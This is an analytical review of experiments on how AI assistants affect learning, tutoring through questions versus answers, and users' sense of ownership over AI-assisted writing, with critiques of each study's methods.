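|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two AI groups are the control average plus the estimated effect. Relative to the control group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% (5.4 points out of 100, with an interval of roughly 1 to 10). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same as the control group's. GPT Tutor users still thought they had done better on the exam, and GPT Base users didn't notice that they had done worse.

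Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers, but its instructions also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers, so it may simply have taught students the wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues found evidence against the idea that bad explanations had misled students. If they had, students should have done worse on exam problems where GPT Base tended to use faulty logic on the matching practice problem, but the researchers found no significant effect. GPT Base's arithmetic slips also lowered students' practice scores about as much as its faulty logic did, though students who were following the working should have caught more of the slips. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Copying is therefore the likelier explanation, and it would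 apply equally to a newer model that makes no mistakes.

### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people with more experience. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and it could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

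The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. Both this experiment and the Turkish one have a headline loss of "17%", but here that means 17 percentage points, about three times the 5.4 points lost on the Turkish exam.

Developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding faults in code. This fits the idea that people learn from getting stuck, although the experiment didn't vary how often they got stuck.

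Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the control group. Complete answers don't easily explain the best and worst scores, however. The highest average, 86%, came from two people who had the AI write their code and then asked it questions until they understood. The lowest, 24%, came from four people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code. The groups were small and people again chose their own approach, so these figures are only a source of ideas.

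In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, despite warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use AI in the test, but describe no such check. Secret AI use in the control group would have exaggerated the effect they found, while secret use by people who had lost access to GPT-5 would have hidden some of it.

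### Complete answers or any help at all

Help from AI doesn't always leave people worse off. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

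The comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Liu's control participants saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they had both practice and feedback. An assistant has more to offer someone who would otherwise be stuck with nothing to learn from.

How people use the assistant probably matters too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Gan and colleagues gave 95 students construction-engineering material to review. Students who had an AI assistant and a structured method for prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had only the lecture slides. For students who had the assistant without the method, the benefit was close to zero (0.09). The researchers, rather than the students, decided who received the guidance, but 95 people in three groups is a small sample.

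Taken together, the trials support the claim that people do worse alone when the assistant has done the part of the work they later have to do themselves, which is narrower than the claim that AI makes people worse at things. A complete answer lets users skip that work by copying it, though they can also study it. Withholding the answer seems to prevent most of the harm, although GPT Tutor's users still learned no more than students with a textbook.

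This also limits what the results imply for ordinary chats. Fan distinguishes people who are still learning a skill from people who are using one they already have. If the woman with the job offer can already write a good letter, she misses little practice she needs by letting the assistant draft one, but someone writing a first formal letter would miss more.

### From fifteen minutes to several months

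Liu's participants spent about 15 minutes on the whole experiment and took the test immediately afterwards, so their loss might disappear overnight or grow with repeated use. Fan reports one longer trial, by Barcaui, in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used the chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without it. This suggests that the loss of knowledge can last, but the trial doesn't show what happens to people who use AI every day.

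The main evidence on daily use comes from Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. They followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a Chinese county over 30 months, during which the share using generative AI rose from almost none to about 80%. Nobody assigned students to use it. The researchers compared the change in each user's results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

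Homework scores rose by 18%, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. But scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. For students who had used AI for two years or more, the estimated losses were 18% in the college entrance exam and 24% in the high-school entrance exam. These two estimates are less certain because the researchers had less data on these exams.

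The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast, who made up about 81% of users after the first five months. Users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam scores, even though their higher homework scores suggest they were using AI for it. This resembles the split between answers and hints in Liu's experiment and has the same weakness, because students chose how long to spend on homework.

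Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, a surprisingly large drop given that students saved less than three hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their study time. Strömberg and colleagues think students were probably using AI for other schoolwork too, and that homework teaches more per hour than other kinds of study. They also have good evidence against the explanation that students turn to AI when they are already losing interest in school. Users and non-users had nearly identical scores beforehand, and only five non-users had a drop of more than 20% in six months. But students reported for themselves when they started using AI, and a comparison like this can't rule out every other cause.

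*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who had qualified for elite contests, perhaps because they used AI to supplement their own practice, not replace it.

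These longer studies make it unlikely that the harm to learning is only a passing effect of a short experiment, but they don't justify assuming that Liu's six-point effect adds up with each day of chatbot use. In the Chinese data, the loss in monthly exam scores grew for about six months and then leveled off. The loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, possibly because students or teachers were adapting. None of these studies measured whether people gave up sooner on hard problems, so the evidence on persistence still comes from single sessions.

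There is even less evidence on whether people lose skills they already have. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) includes an observational study of doctors who had begun using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. The study compared 795 procedures done without AI before the system was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards, and the results raised concern that the doctors had become less skilled. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. The system also only marked suspicious spots on a screen, which is very different from a chatbot writing the answer.

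## Asking questions compared with giving answers

Bastani and colleagues' tutor gave students hints instead of solutions. An assistant can go further and lead users to the answer through a series of questions, which researchers call a Socratic approach. This should keep users thinking, but it also lets the assistant decide what they think about next.

### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussing news items with an AI makes people better at judging new ones alone. They presented their paper, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference. They recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed all three sessions, held two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks.

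In each session, participants first judged whether four news photographs with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed each one with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and judged the item again. GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to persuade participants who were wrong and support those who were right. Finally, participants judged new items without help.

The conversations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The researchers had already removed the six items, out of 55, that the AI got wrong. But when people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

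MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but the week 0 figure comes from a test people took after their first chats. Accuracy on the items they judged at the start of each session, which is a better guide to lasting skill, fell by 6.8 points, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. People may therefore have done worse mainly in the minutes after using the AI, and partly recovered before the next session.

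Nearly all of the 15-point decline was on fake items, and accuracy on real items hardly changed. Guessing should have lowered accuracy on real items, and calling everything real should have raised it, so neither habit alone explains the result, though a mixture of the two could. The study also had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom or harder items in later weeks could explain some of the decline.

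The researchers sorted participants into five types by comparing what they wrote about the AI in week 0 and week 4:

| Type | People | How their comments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive learners | 18 | Doubted the AI at first, later said it had taught them |
| Persistent self-reliant learners | 15 | Used it throughout to check their own judgment |
| Dependency developers | 14 | Went from judging for themselves to letting the AI check |
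| Consistently collaborative learners | 12 | Stayed positive, and came to lean on its tips and sources |
| Growing skeptics | 8 | Were open at first, later said it had taught them little |

These types describe people's attitudes, not their accuracy, and they overlap. Rani and colleagues quote the same participant, who admitted being "fairly passive in this process", as an example of both a growing skeptic and a dependency developer.

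### Which conversations went with better judgment

Rani and colleagues also had a language model label the strategies GPT-4o used in each conversation, such as asking guiding questions or giving away the answer at the start. They then calculated how strongly each strategy correlated with accuracy on fake items, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the chat (−0.18) but higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). Asking people to compare a claim with known facts was associated with lower accuracy afterwards (−0.23). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* says in summary that people tended to do worse later when the AI gave away the answer or mainly presented facts, and better when it asked focused questions.

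The study did not randomly assign these strategies. Every participant talked to an AI with the same persuasive instructions, and the strategies varied between conversations. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the chat. Part of the reason may be that people had learned from earlier sessions, as the researchers suggest. But GPT-4o also received each person's first judgment, so it may have given the answer more often to people who had got it wrong and asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes.

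Each correlation is also based on only 48 cases. With 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy, there were up to 63 correlations, of which about three would look significant by chance. The link between guiding questions and later accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

Some kinds of question were correlated with worse results. People who were asked how confident they were did much worse afterwards (−0.42). Playing devil's advocate was correlated with much lower accuracy during the chat (−0.56), though that figure is based on only six cases. If these correlations reflect real effects, the kind of question an assistant asks matters.

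### The same point as a question and as an explanation

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. They were randomly assigned to receive no feedback, an explanation from an AI that was always correct, or the relevant information as a question.

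Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, reproduces one of the items. The table paraphrases that item's statement and question. The explanation is an invented example of the same point in the other form.

| | Wording |
|---|---|
| Statement | Government action cannot achieve equality of opportunity. Britain's 2010 equality bill ended in repeal. |
| As a question | If one British bill didn't bring about equality of opportunity, does it follow that no other government action could? |
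| As an explanation | The argument is invalid, because the failure of one bill doesn't show that all government action must fail. |

(The task was to judge the logic, not the facts. Britain's Equality Act 2010 is still in force.)

MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who received questions recognized flawed statements significantly better than people who received explanations or no feedback. Those who received questions also had a stronger wish to check other sources.

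The question and the explanation contain almost the same information, so the benefit probably came from people having to take the last step themselves. That step is very short, though, because the question already identifies the weak point and "does it follow" strongly suggests that the answer is no. The reported improvement is also for flawed statements, and a question that made people suspicious of every argument would produce the same improvement. Their results on sound arguments would help rule that out. The experiment measured judgments made with the AI's feedback, so it doesn't show that people became better at spotting flaws without it.

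### Questions after a mistake

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested people after the help was removed. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't turn a simple fencing problem into an equation. Everyone attempted three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt: the correct equation alone, the equation with a standard explanation, both of these plus an AI's explanation of the person's mistake, or a conversation with a Socratic tutor.

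In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2*x* + 2*y*. When the tutor asked how the gate changed that, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant arrived at the intended answer, 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

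The tutor led people to a correct equation after 64% of their mistakes. When everyone worked without help on harder versions of the practice problems, the tutor's users scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had read explanations (p = 0.048). They did no better on two questions that went beyond what they had practiced. People who got explanations or tutoring rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the correct equation did, but they didn't reliably outscore them.

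Asher and colleagues predicted that the tutor would bring no benefit and feel like hard work. Instead, its users found the session less frustrating and more interesting than people who read explanations did, even though it took 13 minutes instead of about 7. The extra time makes the result harder to interpret, because each mistake led to several more attempts at the problem, which gave the tutor's users more practice as well as more questions. A fairer test of questioning would give the people who read explanations another six minutes of fencing problems.

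### Instructors who wanted suggestions

People with a practical problem were less enthusiastic. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) asked 41 college instructors and teaching staff to discuss a teaching problem with two chatbots for ten minutes each. The Socratic version asked short questions about the problem and its causes before turning to strategies. The "narrative" version gave long lists of suggestions and examples.

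| Median per conversation | Socratic | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the instructor | 10 | 4 |
| Words from the instructor | 160 | 106 |
| Words from the chatbot | 431 | 1,765 |
| Instructor's share of the words, from these medians | 27% | 6% |

Twenty-one instructors preferred the narrative version overall, and 13 preferred the Socratic one. But when asked what they had learned that they would use in their next class, 18 said it came from the Socratic version and 13 from the narrative one. Only 39% named the same version both times.

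Some instructors found the questions frustrating. One said of the Socratic chatbot, "I just want it to give me the solution." Another said of the narrative version, "Listing ten things is overwhelming", and a third wanted something in between. Instructors with at least three years' experience clearly rated the narrative version's advice as easier to act on, while less experienced ones had no consistent preference.

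Chen and colleagues didn't test what anyone had learned, so when people said they had learned from a chatbot, that was only their opinion. People may also remember an idea better, or give the conversation more credit for it, if they had to put it into words themselves. The two versions ran on different models, so their advice may have differed in quality as well as style. The Socratic one used a version of Llama 2 that the researchers had trained for the purpose, while the narrative one used ChatGPT.

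Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to judge assistants by which answer people like. Asking people what they learned isn't reliable either, because students in the Turkish trial misjudged their own exam results. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, people both liked the Socratic tutor and did better with it, so questions can be useful without being unpleasant. Those participants had just made a mistake and were about to take a test, whereas the instructors had ten minutes to get ideas for a problem they already wanted to solve.

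### From discussion to revision

Discussing an essay is of limited use if the student doesn't apply the discussion to the writing. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) presents MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot designed to help students do this. MAIKE looks for weak points in a student's draft, chooses one and asks about it. In "Think" mode it questions the student's reasoning, and in "Write" mode it helps them plan a revision without supplying the wording.

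In an example the researchers made up, a student writes that getting the right answer means having learned something. MAIKE asks how a right answer shows that. The student realizes the answer might have been copied and decides to add that a person who has learned should be able to explain it and solve a similar problem alone.

The researchers randomly assigned 65 secondary-school students in Switzerland to MAIKE or an ordinary educational chatbot. Both chatbots used the same language model, had the same two modes and were told not to write any of the essay. The study therefore compared a structured series of questions with general tutoring, and neither group could get a finished answer.

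Students in both groups sent about the same number of messages. With MAIKE, 56% of the messages dealt with the argument itself, such as a reason or a counterexample, compared with 44% in the other group. In the rest, students mostly discussed wording or grammar, or asked for feedback. The difference between the groups was no longer significant after correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.087).

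About 40% of students improved their essay scores. Students who more often moved from discussing an idea to revising the essay tended to gain more, though that may be because stronger or keener students do this more often. MAIKE's users went straight from a message about an idea to a substantial edit 17% of the time, compared with 23% in the other group, and they more often returned to the chat after an edit. Favero and colleagues describe this as a more iterative way of working. It could also mean that a tutor that always has another question keeps students talking when they could be writing. The differences are small, and the researchers treat the study as exploratory.

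### Fewer words, more control

The Socratic chatbot for instructors was much less quantitatively dominant than the narrative one. It wrote about a quarter as many words, and the instructors wrote more. But it was probably more sequentially dominant, because instructors have to answer a question, or openly refuse to, before the conversation can go anywhere else, whereas they can respond to a list of ten suggestions by asking about only one or changing the subject.

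The topics fit this interpretation. Instructors began both chats with the same problem, but nearly two thirds of the Socratic chats' content concerned a single theme, classroom practice and helping students recall what they have learned. The narrative chats covered a wider range. But the researchers had trained the Socratic version on conversations based on two popular teaching guides, so its training may have narrowed the discussion more than its questions did.

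In the fencing conversation, the participant opened with an equation and then only answered questions. All three of the tutor's questions succeeded as controlling moves, in Itakura's sense. This is consistent with one of the principles in MAIKE's instructions, which the researchers adapted from a guide to Socratic teaching, that "Whoever asks the question guides the thinking." The tutor also wrote most of the words, so asking questions doesn't guarantee that the user says more.

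For a problem with one right answer, this kind of control seems fairly harmless. The tutor chose the order of the steps, but the participant took each one and could check the result. On a contested question, choosing what to ask can affect a person's opinion. In the experiments in *Beyond argumentation*, an AI asked people with extreme political views to give arguments supporting their position. This moderated their views on one gun-control question significantly more than writing down their reflections did. In a second experiment, which also covered abortion and voter identification, people with extreme views became more willing to donate across party lines.

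An assistant that can moderate opinions by asking questions might also be able to push them in other directions, and its questions give a user less to check than a list of factual claims would. Rahman and colleagues' thinking partners also recommended nothing, yet they briefly shifted what people said mattered to them. The user draws the conclusion in a Socratic conversation, which counts in favor of their epistemic autonomy, but the assistant may have selected most of what they considered in reaching it.

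Giving control back to the user also has a drawback, because users may not ask for help when they need it. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low of Khanmigo, a tutor that students in 18 middle schools could consult during mathematics practice. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and the effect on test scores was small. The fencing tutor started a conversation after every attempt. This may be part of why it worked, in which case some of the benefit of questioning depends on the assistant taking the lead.

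### When a question gets in the way

Assistants ask some questions to get information and others to make the user work something out. In the shorter version of the job-offer chat, the assistant asks what the woman would miss about her present job, which it can't find out any other way. The fencing tutor already had the perimeter but asked for it so that the participant would work it out. Asking for missing information can improve the answer even for someone who doesn't want to learn anything. Questions that leave the work to the user are worth the delay only if the user benefits from doing it, usually because they will have to do it again without help.

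Even people who come to learn can be asked too many questions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM, an AI model for teaching. The tutors often had to step in because LearnLM kept asking Socratic questions after a student had lost patience. The questions may have been good, but a student who has stopped trying to answer them is as disengaged as one who copies a solution.

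The mismatch is greater when the user has another purpose. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages and suggests questions about them. Some of its 18 test users found the questions thought-provoking, while others disliked the tool because it didn't fit what they wanted to find out. Someone looking up a train time or a drug dose doesn't need a conversation about how to work it out. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built Socratic coaches for 19 classes and helpers that explained things on request for 25. Some of these helpers just answered questions about deadlines and course rules.

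The evidence doesn't show that questions suit experts better than beginners, even though beginners have less to answer with. The fencing tutor reduced the sense of effort most among people who had scored lowest beforehand, and the instructors who clearly found the list of suggestions easier to act on were the more experienced ones. An expert may need only one missing idea and can judge a list of ten quickly. A beginner may be unable to use the list but can manage a question that breaks the problem into smaller steps.

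These tutors also had limits on their questioning. The fencing tutor stated the answer if six replies hadn't produced it, and MAIKE's users could press a button to move on, or revise their essay at any time. Such limits matter because a user's first message often doesn't show what they need. A student and a builder could type in the same problem about a yard and a gate, but the student may need to be asked about the perimeter, while the builder needs to know how much fencing to buy. Some commercial assistants let users choose by offering a separate study mode.

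## Share of the writing and the feeling of ownership

People don't need to feel that a calculation is their own work, but they usually put their name on a letter or a story. If an assistant writes most of it, the user may be happy with the text and still feel that it isn't theirs. Researchers who study psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, have mostly varied how much of the writing people do themselves.

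### From three words to a whole story

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked 31 people for four short stories of 150 to 200 words, each based on three given nouns, such as boy, boat and cat. Participants wrote one story themselves. For each of the other three, they wrote a prompt, and GPT-3.5 turned it into a story that they couldn't edit. One prompt had to be three words long, one 50 to 100 words, and one 150 to 200 words. Participants did the four tasks in random order.

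After each story, participants rated their personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection from 1 to 7. The average of the four ratings is the ownership score.

| What the participant wrote | Average words written | Mental demand (1–7) | Ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word prompt | 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Medium prompt | 67 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Long prompt | 160 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
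| The whole story | 171 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

Lengthening the prompt from three words to 67 raised the feeling of ownership by about two points, and the next 93 words added less than one point. Most people with a three-word limit typed only the three nouns, so they contributed nothing of their own. Nearly all the longer prompts (58 of 62) included details of the plot, and the finished stories resembled those prompts more closely.

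People who wrote long prompts wrote almost as much as they did for a whole story, and found it about as mentally demanding. Yet they rated their ownership 1.7 points lower. Joshi and Vogel then asked 34 other people to write even longer prompts, some longer than the story. Ownership stayed between 4.5 and 4.7 for all the AI stories, compared with 6.2 for stories people wrote alone. Effort therefore doesn't fully explain the feeling of ownership. These participants had put in plenty of work and knew their plots well, but GPT-3.5 had generated the final wording.

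Participants could probably guess what the researchers expected, since each of them tried every version. The score also combines feelings that could differ. Joshi and Vogel checked whether the four questions belonged together using Cronbach's alpha, which for four questions with similar variances is

$$\alpha=\frac{4\bar r}{1+3\bar r}$$

where *r̄* is the average correlation between the questions. Their alpha of 0.96 implies an average correlation of about 0.86, so people answered all four questions in nearly the same way. Some of that agreement may come from the design, because someone who has typed three nouns will probably give low ratings for everything. The score can't reveal much about people who feel responsible for a text without feeling attached to it, as many people might with a business letter.

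### Making short prompts a nuisance

Few people would use an assistant that refused short prompts, so Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made them tiresome to send instead. In one version, users had to hold down the send button for up to 60 seconds. In another, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Each word they typed reduced the work, and 150 words removed it. A 15-word prompt required 54 seconds of holding or about 203 movements of the slider.

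In the first experiment, 29 people wrote one prompt with an ordinary button and one with each of these obstacles. In a follow-up, 30 other people did the same, but whenever they stopped typing, an AI suggested ways to expand the prompt, phrased as questions such as how the relationship between the characters affects the story.

| Way of sending the prompt | Median words | Median words with AI suggestions | Median ownership (0–100) | Median ownership with AI suggestions |
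|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 | 19 | 28.3 | 39.5 |
| Held button | 35 | 155 | 41.0 | 59.1 |
| Slider | 49 | 150.5 | 47.5 | 49.4 |

People wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership with both obstacles. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so they may have felt closer to their later stories because they had warmed up. The evidence for the effect on length is better, because Joshi and Vogel randomly assigned 156 people to different buttons in their 2024 paper. Prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary button and about 75 with one people had to hold down. That experiment didn't measure ownership.

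The new results suggest that thinking about the story matters more for ownership than the number of words. In the first experiment, ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50) than with prompt length (0.28). One participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story after using the slider because "I sort of had to work for it". Pumping a slider adds nothing to a story, so the effort alone seems to have deepened this person's connection. That probably wasn't typical, since physical demand didn't correlate significantly with ownership in that experiment.

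When there was an obstacle, the AI suggestions added more than 100 words to the typical prompt, but they didn't significantly increase the feeling of ownership compared with the first experiment. Someone who answers an AI's question about the characters' relationship writes more, but the idea of exploring that relationship came from the AI, which would explain why the extra words had so little effect on ownership.

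However, the sample is too small to settle the matter. With the held button, median ownership was 18 points higher with suggestions than without, but even a difference that large could be chance when comparing 30 people with 29. The follow-up gives a better reason not to rely on word counts. Ownership was significantly higher with the held button than with the slider (p = 0.02), and length can't explain the difference because prompts were about equally long with both.

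### Suggested sentences and suggested paragraphs

People who write in their own document keep control of the final wording, even if an AI supplies some of it. Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, had 131 people write three argumentative essays of at least 250 words during supervised video calls. They wrote one essay without AI. For the other two, they could press a key to see five suggestions from GPT-3, for either the next sentence or the next paragraph, and could edit whatever they accepted.

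| Compared with writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–20) | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Satisfaction with the essay (1–20) | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Quality rated by two readers (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |

Paragraph suggestions reduced people's feeling of ownership the most, even though they made the essays slightly better. Quality improved most for people who didn't write regularly, by about half a point. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that isolated sentences interrupted people's train of thought, while a paragraph gave them a structure to work with.

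Overall workload didn't change significantly either, though ownership fell by more than a quarter with paragraph suggestions. This is another sign that effort isn't the only source of the feeling of ownership. But the workload score also averages in physical effort and time pressure, so it could have missed a drop in how hard people thought.

Dhillon and colleagues also report that people wrote worse essays after losing the paragraph suggestions, and interpret this as over-reliance, but the study's design can't support that conclusion. In all three task orders, anyone who wrote another essay after the one with paragraph suggestions wrote it alone. The drop may only mean that people write worse without help than with it. To detect over-reliance, the researchers would need to compare these essays with those of people who wrote alone first.

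### Signing a postcard the AI wrote

People often put their own names on texts they don't regard as theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written one, picked one from three AI-written options, and were given one without a choice. They then marked who each text should belong to on a line from "me" to "AI".

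When asked who should own the text, people leaned toward the AI for all three kinds of AI postcard, and choosing or editing made no detectable difference. Those who felt more in control leaned more toward themselves. This question may not measure quite what Joshi and Vogel measured, because it is about who *should* own the text, and any share people gave the AI reduced their own.

Participants also posted the cards on a website with a blank author field. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch between ownership and credit the AI ghostwriter effect.

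The effect depends heavily on how people are asked to name the author. A blank author field gives no hint that a program is a possible answer. In a second study, 96 people received a finished postcard and chose its authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 of them named the AI. When the researchers said that a person called Sasha had written the card, 79 named Sasha. Draxler and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but their test statistic is larger than a gap of eight people can produce. There is therefore only weak evidence that people are less willing to credit an AI than a person.

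People who don't credit the AI aren't necessarily being dishonest. Some participants considered it a tool and pointed out that nobody credits Word or Google Docs. Others thought the recipient would be offended that they hadn't bothered to write the card themselves, which is closer to a reason for hiding the AI's role. In the second study, feelings of ownership correlated only weakly with naming the AI (0.24), so readers can't infer much from a signature about whether the person feels the text is theirs.

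### Essays, memory and brain recordings

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, compared participants' sense of ownership with their memory of what they had written and with recordings of their brain activity. Over three sessions, 18 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without any tool. In a fourth session, 18 of the 54 returned and switched conditions, so that former ChatGPT users wrote without a tool and those who had written without one used ChatGPT.

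The ChatGPT group reported the least ownership and had the most trouble quoting from their own essays. The search-engine group could quote theirs about as well as the group with no tool. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that this doesn't fit the idea that memory gets worse with each increase in outside help. A simpler explanation is that people are better at remembering sentences they composed than sentences they accepted from ChatGPT.

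Quoting is also a narrow test, because someone can forget an essay's exact words and still explain its argument. According to Stanković and colleagues, the researchers also asked participants about their arguments but didn't report the answers. The paper's results and discussion sections also contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

The researchers recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. They calculated connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes were related. Connectivity was generally weakest in the ChatGPT group. This is evidence that writing with ChatGPT differs from composing alone, as expected when ChatGPT does some of the composing.

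Differences in connectivity don't measure how well anyone was reasoning, because they can also reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation, as Stanković and colleagues note. The pattern wasn't uniform either. By their count, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools in the beta frequency band. A "significant connection" in this study is a pair of electrodes for which one group's signal was stronger than another's, so counting such pairs doesn't show how strong any group's connectivity was overall.

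The statistics raise further doubts. The researchers ran up to 1,000 connectivity tests but did not make clear how they corrected for false positives. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study like this needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual standard of 80% would still require roughly 100. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into the experiment.

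The paper's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", which suggests harm that outlasts the use of ChatGPT. Only the fourth session could test for this, but it reused essay topics that participants had already written about and had no comparison group that returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before. This makes it hard to separate the effects of familiarity and switching tools from any lasting effect of ChatGPT. The finding about ownership is more believable, mainly because larger experiments found the same thing.

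### Showing who wrote what

Some newer tools try to protect ownership by making the AI's contribution easier to see. For *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon built an editor that suggests one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asks. The suggestion appears in gray and turns black if the writer accepts it.

In one study, 176 people each wrote an email alone, a project proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. About 30% of the words in the two assisted texts came from the AI. The type of text may also affect how much ownership people feel, so the AI may not account for the whole difference.

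Half of the participants had provided a sample of their own writing, and the AI matched its suggestions to their style. These participants scored 0.43 points higher on ownership, although the AI wrote about five percentage points more of their text. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage because the suggestions fit the writer's voice. It also means people can feel more like the author while writing less of the text. Part of the increase in ownership may come from the small effort of supplying the sample. Draxler and colleagues found no such increase when they matched postcards to people's style, but they had only 15 people in each group.

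The experiment doesn't show whether the gray text helps, because everyone who used the AI saw it. The difference in color also disappears once a writer accepts a sentence, so a finished draft doesn't show who wrote which part. Draxler and colleagues proposed but didn't test a more lasting record, in which clicking on an author's name, including the AI's, would highlight that author's passages.

In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) attached the AI's comments to the words they were about, as a human editor might. Writers who got feedback this way made more targeted revisions than those who got it in a chat window, and reported more control and ownership, but also more mental effort. It is unclear whether they felt more ownership because they could see what each comment referred to or because they had worked harder on the revisions.

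### When the user wanted only the text

The feeling of ownership isn't always worth preserving. The woman with the job offer needs a polite, correct acceptance letter, and she may never think about it again. There would be no point in making her pump a slider to feel closer to it. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer, but would give up part of their payment to have its help.

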